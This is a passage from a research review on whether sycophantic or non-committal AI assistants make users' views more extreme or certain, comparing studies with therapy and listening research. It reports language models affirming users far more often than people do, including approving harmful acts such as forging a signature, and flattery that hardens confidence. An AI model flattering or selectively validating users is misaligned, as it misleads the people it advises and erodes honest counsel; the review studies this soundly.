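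Under a separate rule, the AI must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. If the manager's chance of finding a better job is 60%, an assistant that convinces her it is 90% breaks this rule, while one that corrects an inflated estimate doesn't. Carroll and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between the two cases and counts both as influence.

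Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget and the choice of reference policy. That choice of policy can determine whether an assistant counts as influencing a preference. If the reference is a friend who flatters everyone, a flattering assistant counts as having no influence.

Kanwal and Tran's formula can also miss hardening, because it compares averages. In Batista and Griffiths's model, an agreeable chatbot makes people surer of their first guess while the average belief stays the same. The gap between averages would then be zero, so the assistant would use none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the change because it compares the whole range of outcomes. Kanwal and Tran's formula could detect it too if researchers measured the gap separately for people who leaned each way.

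The right baseline depends on the claim. The natural way to test the claim that deference has no influence is to compare using an assistant with using none. A comparison with search engines or friends would instead show whether people are better off bringing their decisions to an assistant than to whatever they used before.

A third question, for a developer deciding how the assistant should reply, is how each possible answer would affect the manager compared with the others. She has already asked what the assistant thinks, so having no assistant is no longer an option. "You're right to go" might leave her exactly as sure as she would have been without an assistant, but surer of a bad plan than if the assistant had mentioned her savings.

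## Whether agreement by itself makes views more extreme or more certain

An assistant that agrees with the manager also gets her to state her view several times, and it usually adds reasons and facts she hadn't thought of. Any of these could make her surer. To show that agreement alone makes views more extreme or more certain, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the conversation constant. This is difficult because an assistant that stops agreeing usually starts doing something else. Researchers who have tried it have found conflicting results, partly because their comparison assistants did different things.

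### Gun control and other political questions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the person's view of gun control and another to question it. A third version discussed gun control without special instructions, and a fourth, used for comparison, talked about cats and dogs. Before and after the chat, people rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

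*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and certainty fell too. These changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who rated their support for gun control at 75 would move to about 78 after the chatbot agreed with them.

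The validating and questioning chatbots left people about 5 points apart in extremity, and comparison with the control group shows that nearly half of that gap came from the chatbot that challenged people. Without a control group, Rathje and colleagues might have attributed the whole gap to agreement.

The chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The effect was found with a chatbot they had told to validate people, so it may not extend to the ordinary GPT-4o that people were using at the time. The ordinary chatbot may still have had an effect, but probably a smaller one.

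People who talked about pets never had to explain their views on guns, so some of the rise in certainty could come from putting a view into words, which tends to make people clearer about what they think. The questioning chatbot provides a partial check, because people also talked about gun control with it and became less certain. But that chatbot kept objecting, and talking about a view might still make people surer of it when the other party just listens.

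Rathje and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. This fits poorly with the view that users discount agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users correct for flattery by subtracting the slant they expect, so someone who thinks a chatbot is unbiased would subtract nothing. People may instead have discounted some of what the questioning chatbot told them because they thought it was pushing an agenda.

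### Agreement without the facts

The third experiment comes closest to testing agreement by itself. Rathje and colleagues split the validating and questioning chatbots into versions that gave facts about the topic and versions that didn't, and tested them with 1,183 people using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The validating version without facts would tell the manager, "You're right to go, and it makes sense that you feel this way." The version with facts might add that people who leave jobs they dread often report sleeping better.

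When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the questioning one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment.

If this is right, "You're right to go" has little effect on the manager's view unless it comes with reasons. Praise also mattered less than examples or arguments in the experiments by Batista and Griffiths and by Conlon and Schwardmann.

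This result shows only that validation and questioning had similar effects when neither came with facts. Both could in principle have had some effect. The study may also have missed a small difference between them, because dividing 1,183 people among at least four kinds of chatbot leaves fewer than 300 in each, and an effect of two or three points is hard to detect with groups of that size.

Agreement is also harder to separate from facts outside a laboratory. A user who asks an assistant for advice expects reasons, and an assistant that agrees will naturally offer reasons in favour, so the manager would rarely get the version without facts. The experiment therefore mostly shows how agreement hardens views, which matters for anyone trying to prevent it, but it is less reassuring about the agreeable assistants that people actually use.

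### Political experiments that found little change

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, also compared agreement with disagreement and found no effect on how extreme participants' views were. The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. An AI model summarised it, and participants corrected the summary and rated how much they agreed with it. They then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

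Participants who had heard agreement became no more extreme than those who had heard disagreement, whichever party the chatbot claimed to belong to.

Agreement may have had little room to increase extremity, because people were rating summaries of their own opinions and had probably started near the top of the scale. Disagreement would then have had plenty of room to reduce extremity, but it didn't. The experiment also had no group without a chat, so it could not detect any change that all four kinds of conversation produced equally, and it did not measure certainty.

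Agreement did change how participants saw the other party. Compared with people who heard agreement from their own side, people who heard it from a chatbot in the other party felt about 4 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale. They also thought its members were about 11 points closer to them on the issue. These effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. The initial effects suggest that people treated the chatbot's agreement as information about who else shared their view, even though it didn't make them hold the view more strongly.

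*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three types of chatbot, including one that reinforced people's opinions and one that opposed them. The opposing chatbot shifted opinions more than the other two. After talking to the reinforcing chatbot, people expressed more agreement with the next person they talked to online. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement makes people less open to other views, although people can express agreement without being more willing to change their minds.

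*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* varied how agreeable the assistant was and measured how often people moved further from neutral on questions such as banning single-use plastics. The table lists this rate alongside how often each assistant agreed with a user's stated view in a separate test.

| Assistant | Agreed with the user's stated view | People's opinions became more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 19.0% of discussions |
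| No special instructions | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 26.4% |

Making an ordinary assistant much more sycophantic therefore didn't make people more likely to become extreme. Making it less sycophantic may have made them less likely to, but the study didn't test that difference, and with 200 people spread over four assistants it could be due to chance. People changed their ratings in about the same proportion of discussions with every assistant, between 36% and 39%. About half of those changes were towards a more extreme view with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with three-quarters with the ordinary one.

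This pattern could help explain why the ordinary chatbot matters so much in these comparisons. If it already agrees with people most of the time, making it agree more changes little, and researchers who use it as their neutral condition will underestimate the effect of agreement. But Rathje and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because their ordinary chatbot increased the extremity of people's views less than the validating one did.

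### Feeling in the right

The largest effects come from research on personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues studied eleven models and found that they affirm users 49% more often than people do. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature. They measured affirmation by taking the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action and calculating the share that approved.

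On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models approved 48% more. Cheng and colleagues describe the 48% as a difference from the human rate, so it probably means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models also approved in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones.

These rates leave out every answer that neither approved nor disapproved outright. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice were explicit enough to count. A model can therefore have an 87% approval rate among those answers and still usually avoid giving a verdict. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they count implicit approval.

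They then ran three experiments on how approval affects people, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read one AI reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that did one or the other. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

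| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects are differences between affirmation and disapproval on the seven-point scale. Even the smallest has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero (−0.75 to −0.22). Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after affirmation.

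For real conflicts, the effect on how much people felt they were in the right was half as large as in the first experiment. People discussing their own lives knew far more about what had happened than they could learn from a short story, and many had presumably made up their minds long ago. This may not fully explain the smaller effect, because a live chat also differs from a single written reply in other ways.

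People trusted the reply less and thought it was of lower quality when it was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, but it influenced them about as much either way. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. This is what one would expect if people were treating approval as evidence, as the manager did when she took a selective adviser's endorsement to mean that her plan was good. Many participants described the sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

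The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who had snapped at a friend might therefore come away surer of being right either because the assistant agreed or because nothing in the conversation made them think about the friend. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment makes the second explanation more plausible, because it also suggests that what an agreeable assistant includes and leaves out matters more than its approval.

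### Disapproval or neutrality as the comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no group that received neither. Their results therefore show that an assistant's verdict can strongly influence how people judge their own behaviour, but not how much of the difference came from affirmation. The affirmed participants might have felt just as much in the right without consulting an assistant, in which case the whole difference would have come from disapproval.

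The difference may not be hardening either, because hardening strengthens a view without changing its direction. The ratings run from being in the wrong to being in the right, with a midpoint of 4. The figures for the first experiment imply averages of about 3.3 after disapproval and 5.3 after affirmation, so many participants in the two groups must have reached opposite conclusions about the same conflict. In the live chats, however, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, so the typical person in both groups felt at least slightly in the right.

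Adding a neutral assistant would have helped, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the example of a user who explains their view and asks what to do. A model that offers suggestions without questioning the user's account may seem to accept it.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from that study, built a neutral assistant in two steps. They had GPT-4o write an answer without any instruction about whose side to take, then had the model remove any remaining validation. They checked that participants saw the result as less validating than the sycophantic version, which reduces the risk that people took the neutral replies as approval.

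Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,099 people to test their suspicion that sycophantic assistants were turning people against their friends and families. They compared how a sycophantic assistant and a neutral one affected the way people saw conflicts. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

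The size of the later study gives some support to the idea that disapproval produced all of the effect in the earlier experiments. If affirmation caused half of the one-point difference in the live chats, as it did for roughly half of the gap in extremity over gun control, its effect would be about 0.3 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues would very probably have detected an effect of that size on blame if they divided their 1,099 participants evenly between two assistants.

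But affirmation could make people feel more in the right without making them blame someone else more. A person who snapped at a friend, for example, may decide that the outburst was understandable without deciding that the friend was at fault. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the affirming assistant with the neutral one on the original question of who was in the right.

A smaller experiment by the same team suggests that affirmation does affect how sure people feel. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant. Those who used the sycophantic assistant rated it 0.39 standard deviations higher than users of the neutral assistant rated theirs on giving them certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next. But participants were rating how much support the assistant gave, and someone can say an assistant made them feel confident without having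 become more certain of any particular view.

### Spoken conversations about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence against the idea that an agreeable manner hardens views. Talking to an assistant that was nearly always agreeable did not leave people further apart and, if anything, brought them closer together. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, lasting about ten minutes on average. The researchers told the assistant to argue that feminism has not gone far enough, to argue that it has gone too far, or gave it no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead.

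This control group at least partly accounts for the possibility that explaining a view changes it, because its members also had to put their opinions into words. Their opinions hardly changed. Compared with them, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the assistant argued for that position and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite one. The assistant without a position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

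That assistant moved people further if they had started out disagreeing with the position it tended towards. The estimates imply that two people who began 5 points apart would end up about 0.6 points closer together than if they had just recorded their views. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also brought people's choices closer together, and the two results may have a similar cause. The assistant without a position praised or validated what people said in nearly every conversation, but it also brought in new facts or examples in 73% of them.

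Frantzi and colleagues then looked at whether sycophancy was associated with changes in opinion. They had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify each transcript as sycophantic or not. It classified 98% of conversations as sycophantic when the assistant had no assigned position and about 87% when it had either assigned position. After the researchers controlled for people's starting opinions and the assistant's instructions, people's final opinions were 0.05 points closer to "not far enough" after sycophantic conversations than after the others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

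This evidence is weaker than it seems because, going by the percentages, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, including about three with the assistant that had no position. The uncertainty in a comparison between two groups depends on √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), so most of it comes from the smaller group. The estimate had a standard error of 0.25, which would have been about 0.14 if the same 452 conversations had been evenly divided.

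The standard error is 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval for sycophancy's effect runs from about −0.54 to 0.44. The assistant without a position moved opinions by 0.37 points, and the one that argued feminism had gone too far moved them by 0.38. Sycophancy could have had an effect as large as these, in either direction, and Frantzi and colleagues might well have failed to detect it.

Measuring only the overall shift would also miss any hardening that pushed people outwards in both directions. Frantzi and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing whether the effect of sycophancy depended on people's starting scores. Hardening would make this estimate positive, because people who started with higher scores would be pushed higher. The estimate was −0.13 (standard error 0.09), which suggests slight moderation and is compatible with only a little hardening.

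This second test is the better evidence against hardening, but the researchers didn't decide which conversations would be sycophantic. An assistant may have been less sycophantic with people who argued back or whose views were hard to accommodate, and those people may have been more or less ready than others to change their minds. Frantzi and colleagues therefore describe these results as associations, not causal estimates.

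The study's definition of sycophancy is also broader than agreement, because it includes softening or deflecting a disagreement until the user's position is effectively uncontested. When GPT-4o was arguing that feminism has gone too far, it addressed the reasoning of 92% of users who shared that position but only 24.5% of those who opposed it. An assistant that politely changed the subject could count as sycophantic even though it had been told to argue with the user. The study therefore provides more evidence about the effects of an accommodating manner than about the effects of telling people they are right.

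Sycophancy made people enjoy the conversation more, feel more closely aligned with the assistant and find it more persuasive, although there was no sign that it had persuaded them more.

### Where the designs explain the differences

The table lists the main results by what the agreeing assistant was compared with. A dash means the comparison isn't relevant to that outcome.

| Study | Kind of view | Compared with | Position or extremity | Certainty or conviction |
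|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Political attitudes | Chat about pets | More extreme, by 2.68 points | More certain, by 4.04 points |
| Rathje and colleagues, no facts given | Political attitudes | Questioning chatbot | No difference in extremity | – |
| Kim and colleagues | A political issue of the person's choice | Disagreeing chatbot | No difference in extremity | – |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy opinions | Ordinary assistant | No clear difference | No difference in average change |
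| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly unfamiliar choices | No chat | Choices no further apart | More certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Own conduct in a conflict | Disapproving assistant | – | More in the right, by 1 to 2 points out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, single chat | Other people's conduct in a conflict | Neutral assistant | No more blame | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Personal decisions | Neutral assistant | – | No significant difference |
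| Frantzi and colleagues | Feminism | Less sycophantic conversations | No association | – |

How large the effect of agreement looks depends a good deal on the comparison condition. It looks largest when an agreeing assistant is compared with a disapproving one, which moves people the other way, and usually looks weak or absent when the comparison is an ordinary or neutral assistant. Rathje and colleagues' gun-control experiment separated the effects of agreement and challenge, which were similar in size. There is no reason to expect the same proportions for other topics, but disapproval probably contributed to the large effects on personal conflicts.

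Some of the remaining differences between the studies' results come from what researchers measured. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain but did not move their choices further apart, so a study that measured only choices would have found no effect. Rathje and colleagues also found a larger change in certainty than in extremity, though the two scales may not be comparable. If agreement mainly makes people more certain of the position they already hold, Kim and colleagues and Frantzi and colleagues were less likely to detect an effect, because they measured only positions.

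Agreement and disagreement left people equally extreme in Kim and colleagues' experiment but about 5 points apart over gun control, and the designs don't explain the difference. Both experiments used short chats with American adults about contested political issues, and Kim and colleagues had the larger sample. Their participants had picked issues they cared about, and stronger opinions may be harder to move. Their chatbot, which spoke as a member of a party, may also have offered mostly opinions. That would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that agreement and disagreement have similar effects when the chatbot gives no facts, but nobody has compared the facts in the two sets of conversations.

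The results on certainty are also inconsistent. In tasks without a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more than their ordinary one did, even though both groups had a conversation. The similar rises in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* and the lack of a difference over three weeks would instead fit the explanation that any conversation makes people surer, so that agreement seems to increase certainty only when the comparison group has no conversation about the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people making ten decisions each, which makes small differences easier to detect than with the 200 people and three discussions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the three-week study, which followed 1,364 people through as many as twelve conversations.

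The kind of view may matter as well. Participants in the three-week study discussed decisions from their own lives, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly faced problems they had never seen before. Agreement may have less effect on a choice someone has been considering for a year than on one she leaned towards a minute ago. However, a short chat with a validating chatbot made people more certain of their opinions on gun control, which people have usually held for years.

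## Whether holding back disagreement is neutral

If telling the manager that she is right can make her more certain, a developer might prefer an assistant that gives no judgement and says, "Only you can know whether it's time. This is your decision." This answer is the strongest candidate for a neutral fallback because it contains no endorsement, praise or one-sided facts. But giving it is still an action, and it would be neutral only if it left her preferences at the inaction baseline, where they would have been had the assistant not acted.

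### An experiment with three moral dilemmas

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, compared withheld disagreement with affirmation and with a balanced style. In Korean-language conversations, they asked 31 people what they would do in three imagined situations. In the first, a friend has confessed to a hit-and-run, and an innocent person is now on trial for it. In the second, a friend's fiancé checks into a hotel with another woman three months before the wedding. In the third, participants can rescue a homeless sibling only by spending the money they saved for their own marriage.

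For each dilemma, participants chose one of two options and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then discussed the choice with GPT-4o and answered the same questions again. Each participant used all three styles of assistant, one per dilemma, in varying order. The affirming assistant supported the person's choice and criticised the alternative. The withholding assistant avoided advice and judgement and left the decision to the user. The balanced assistant weighed both options and sometimes encouraged people to reconsider.

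| Style | Change in confidence | Openness to being wrong (1 to 7) | How supportive it seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | +9.0 | 4.09 | 6.42 |
| Withholding | +8.4 | 4.29 | 5.07 |
| Balanced | +4.7 | 5.18 | 3.87 |

People changed their choice in only three of 93 sessions (3.2%). Confidence rose 4.3 points more with the affirming assistant than with the balanced one, and 3.7 points more with the withholding assistant. Withholding disagreement therefore raised confidence almost as much as affirming did. Ryu and colleagues call both differences from the balanced assistant significant but give no test result for them, although they give one for open-mindedness.

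Open-minded thinking was significantly lower with both deferring assistants than with the balanced one, and did not differ significantly between the two deferring assistants. The column in the table covers one of its three parts, which includes whether people considered that they might be wrong. The other two parts showed the same pattern.

Ryu and colleagues also measured how responsible people felt for a decision, a feeling one might expect to be stronger after an assistant has told them the decision is theirs. The differences between the styles narrowly missed significance, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

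### What the withholding assistant left out

Ryu and colleagues also counted types of wording in the assistants' 514 messages. The withholding assistant used words of praise such as "admirable" about as rarely as the balanced one, roughly once in every eight messages. Phrases that left the decision to the user were not significantly more common in its messages than in those of the other two. The clearest difference was in contrasts such as "on the other hand", which the balanced assistant used about ten times as often as the withholding one.

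The withholding assistant may therefore have made people more confident by leaving out the other side rather than by stressing that the choice was theirs. This would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts mattered more than validation. The experiment shows little about the effect of saying "This is your decision", since people heard similar phrases in every condition.

The lack of a group without an assistant is a bigger problem. Participants opened each conversation by completing the sentence "My current choice is ___ because ___", and stating a view repeatedly can make people clearer about it. The results don't show how much explaining their choices would have raised people's confidence without an assistant. If it would have raised confidence by 8 points, the withholding assistant had almost no effect and the balanced one kept confidence down. If it would have raised confidence by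 only 2 points, all three assistants raised it further.

The balanced assistant was also not a pure control, because it was instructed to present the case for the alternative when necessary. One participant complained that it "kept opposing" by asking whether they had thought of something. Others said that answering its objections made their thoughts more concrete and made them more confident, so even the 4.7-point rise with this assistant may partly reflect people feeling that they had answered its objections.

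Lower scores on the measure of open-mindedness may partly reflect what the assistants did rather than how willing people were to change their minds. Participants answered it only after the conversation, and it included statements such as "I was able to learn from challenging questions." Someone whose assistant had asked no challenging questions could hardly agree. Giving everyone the same new argument afterwards would have been an independent test.

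With 31 people, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-to-large effects, so the two deferring styles may differ in ways it missed. Each participant also had just one session, about fictional friends and siblings. The results are the most direct evidence available on withheld disagreement, but fairly weak evidence that it hardens people's views.

### Silence read as approval

In interviews afterwards, most people described the withholding assistant as insincere, and some felt that it had abandoned its role as a counsellor. One said there was "no sincerity" in being told that the choice was up to them. But some took its reticence as approval. One relaxed and thought they "could push forward with this decision", and another felt that the assistant was guiding them from their own position.

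People may have reacted so differently because they had different expectations of what the assistant would have said about a bad choice. Suppose the manager is again 60% sure that resigning is a good plan, and thinks the assistant would raise a doubt about 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. Hearing no doubt is then 2.25 times as likely if her plan is good (0.9/0.4), which raises her odds from 1.5 to about 3.4, a probability of 77%. That is slightly higher than the 75% she reached in the earlier example after an explicit endorsement.

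A colleague who thinks the assistant never raises doubts about anyone's plans would learn nothing from its silence and should stay at 60%. On this account, withheld disagreement most influences users who expect candour. "This is your decision" would therefore be a stronger signal from an assistant that usually warns people about bad ideas than from one that never does.

The numbers are invented, but people do seem to make this kind of inference. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

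Feeling abandoned could also make people less open. Ryu and colleagues suggest that affirmation made people feel their reasoning was complete, while withheld judgement made many feel that the conversation had nothing more to offer. Both groups stopped considering alternatives. But the assistant may not have strengthened the second group's views, since people who give up on an unhelpful conversation might just keep the views they already had.

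### The dispute over non-directive therapy

Therapists argued about whether one can respond to a person without steering them long before chatbots existed. In the 1940s, the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed a non-directive therapy in which the client decided what to talk about and what to conclude. *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946) held that a counsellor's acceptance should involve neither approval nor disapproval. *The Non-Directive Method in Counseling and Teaching* (Morrow, 1954) described the method as free of reassurance, criticism and direction. By that standard, telling a client who is considering resigning "You're right to go" is as much of a mistake as saying "Don't resign."

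Rogers expected his therapy to change people. He thought the therapist's acceptance would help clients accept themselves, and that they would then grow in a healthy direction of their own. He claimed only that the therapist didn't choose the direction. Defenders of deference need a stronger claim, because an assistant can strengthen a preference without having chosen it.

Critics doubted even the weaker claim. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote that interviewers had shaped people's speech with "very slight reinforcements and punishments" (reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2023). If he was right, a therapist could steer a client with a warmer tone or a murmur at the right moment.

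In 1966, the psychologist Charles Truax looked for such steering in Rogers's own work. He took short excerpts from recordings of one long, successful therapy. Clinical psychologists rated how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was in each excerpt. The excerpts were also rated on nine features of the client's talk, including insight and anxiety. If Rogers's acceptance was unconditional, his warmth and empathy should not have depended on what the client had just said.

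Truax found that Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine features. For example, he was more empathic or accepting when the client showed insight. Four of those five features changed over the therapy as reinforcement would predict, while three of the other four showed no such change. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, recalls that Rogers was unaware of responding selectively and denied that he did.

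Truax's result is limited evidence. He studied one client, and chose a case that had gone well. Clients in successful therapy presumably gain insight whether or not anybody rewards them. A therapist may also find a clear, insightful remark easier to understand than a muddled one, so his reply would seem more empathic even if he had no preference between them. Brodley, in *Client-Centered Therapy*, stresses that Rogers did not intend to found a school with a set practice, which makes one case a poor basis for judging the approach.

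Also, Rogers seems to have encouraged a way of talking rather than a conclusion. A client who gained insight might have decided to leave her job or to stay in it. Truax's finding therefore shows that a therapist can respond selectively without meaning to, but not that Rogers led clients towards particular choices.

### Steering by reflection

Motivational interviewing, which uses selective listening deliberately, provides better evidence that such listening can influence people. William Miller first developed the method for problem drinkers. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing and reflects them back, while avoiding argument. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose describe an experiment that randomly assigned drinkers to this style or a confrontational one, with the same counsellors using both. Clients in the reflective sessions voiced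 about twice as many reasons for change and half as much resistance.

Confrontation probably produced some of that gap, since people who feel attacked defend themselves. Clients who resisted more went on to drink more, but how often clients spoke in favour of change did not predict how much they drank. The experiment therefore shows that reflection can change what people say, but it is weaker evidence that saying it changed what they did.

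The same techniques work in an assistant that gives no advice. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes a chatbot instructed to offer reflections and not to advise smokers without permission, but also to guide them towards positive change when they are ready. A smoker might notice only that the chatbot repeats his words. An assistant may also lean one way without being told to, as GPT-4o did when it moved opinions on feminism despite having no assigned position.

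Miller thinks counsellors should sometimes avoid steering, for example when a client is deciding whether to have children, and should sometimes steer, as with a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. He warns that a counsellor can easily favour one side by accident. To stay neutral, the counsellor has to give both sides equal attention when asking questions, reflecting answers and summing up.

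By this standard, following the user's lead isn't neutral. The manager talks mostly about dread because it is on her mind. An assistant that reflects what she dwells on will mostly repeat her reasons for leaving and invite her to elaborate, even if it has no bias of its own. Miller's version of neutrality would require it to also ask what she would miss if she left.

Giving both sides equal attention also affects people. In four experiments by Gergana Nenkov and Peter Gollwitzer in 2012, considering the pros and cons of a goal made undecided people less committed to it and made people who had already decided more committed. The researchers thought the people who had decided were defending their decision. Discussing both sides might therefore weaken the manager's wish to resign if she is still wavering, or strengthen it if she has privately made up her mind.

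### Listening without judgement

Experiments on listening offer the best evidence that an accepting response can make people less fixed in their views. Across four experiments in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* (2017), Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro found that an empathic, nonjudgmental listener made speakers more aware of their own ambivalence and made their attitudes less extreme.

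Psychologists often calculate ambivalence from separate ratings of the good and bad sides of something:

ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

Here *P* is how positive the good side is and *N* how negative the bad side is, each from 0 to 10. Suppose the manager rates the good side of leaving 8 and the bad side 2. Her ambivalence is 5 − 6 = −1. After talking to a good listener, she still rates the good side 8 but raises the bad side to 5, having remembered the savings and some colleagues she likes. She still wants to leave, but her ambivalence rises to 6.5 − 3 = 3.5, and the gap between the two sides shrinks from 6 points to 3.

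The researchers think this happens because people worry less about being judged, and so have less need to defend their view. Speakers who noticed more contradictions in their attitudes didn't feel correspondingly more torn. The speaker's view softens even though the listener offers no disagreement, which is nearly the reverse of what critics of deference would predict.

In related experiments, though, people who had a good listener also became clearer about what they thought, although listening didn't independently make them more convinced that they were correct. Someone can therefore come away with a milder opinion and a firmer sense that it is their own. Many of these studies also compared attentive listeners with distracted or poor ones. Being ignored may make people overstate their case, so part of the apparent softening could come from exaggeration in the comparison group.

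Results on political topics are mixed. *Listening to understand*, another set of four experiments, found that good listening during disagreements made speakers' attitudes less extreme. But *Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) studied political conversations and found that good listening consistently made people more open to their opponents without changing their political attitudes. In that paper's last study, 741 people only watched a video of a listener and imagined talking to them, which may be a weak substitute for being heard.

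AlphaGalileo's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* describes a large field experiment on immigration in which non-judgemental listening improved how people felt about a conversation but did not make a persuasive story more effective. The story produced lasting changes in attitudes with or without the listening. The experiment did not test whether people reconsider their views when nobody is trying to persuade them.

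### Reflecting a view and endorsing it

A good listener and an assistant that withholds disagreement both decline to judge, so that alone can't explain why only the listener seems to make people more open. Part of the difference may be that a good listener asks follow-up questions and dwells on the parts of the answer that don't fit together. An assistant that tells the manager "This is your decision" gives them little reason to say more.

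An assistant can report her view without endorsing it by saying "You feel you can't stay" instead of "You can't stay." But the content of such a reply can still be one-sided, as a comparison of four possible replies shows.

| Reply to the manager | Vouches for her plan | Includes her own doubts |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right to go." | Yes | No |
| "So it has come down to your sanity or this job." | No | No |
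| "This is your decision." | No | No |
| "You dread going in, and you also brought up your four months of savings." | No | Yes |

The last reply only mirrors her, adding no fact or argument that she didn't supply. It would also suit a colleague with the same worries who leaned towards staying. Yet it could make her more aware of her ambivalence, because it mentions the savings alongside the dread. Whether mirroring strengthens a view may therefore depend on which parts of that view the assistant repeats. If a user mentions no doubts, the assistant has none to repeat and would have to ask about them.

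### Tests with AI

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) is the closest test of listening by an AI. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans chatted with a bot running on GPT-4o-mini. In the political conversations, the bot argued against one of each participant's most polarised views. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's position and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about something non-political.

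People whose views the bot had argued against ended up with less extreme views than the control group. Compared with the blunt style, the listening style made them warmer towards human opponents and more willing to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. This suggests people can respond to good listening even when they know the listener is a machine. But the bot disagreed with everyone in the political conditions, so the experiment can't show what listening does by itself.

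Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, tested an AI interviewer that prompted people to state and examine their own views. Compared with a chat about everyday life, the interviewer increased support for refugees by 2.9 percentage points in the UK and 5.5 points in Kenya. It had no significant effect on support for refugee policies in either country, and in the UK it did no better than a flyer of arguments.

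If the increase in support is real, an assistant can move people's views mainly by asking about them. But the researchers designed the interview to increase support for refugees, so it resembles motivational interviewing more than Rogers's therapy. They also measured whether people became more supportive, not whether they became more ambivalent or less certain.

Other studies have used machines as listeners but measured different things. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) had a robot reflect back feelings and content to some of its 60 participants, and examined how much people disclosed and how engaged they were. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to a supportive AI or human, and the preference studied was whether they would rather talk to the AI or the human.

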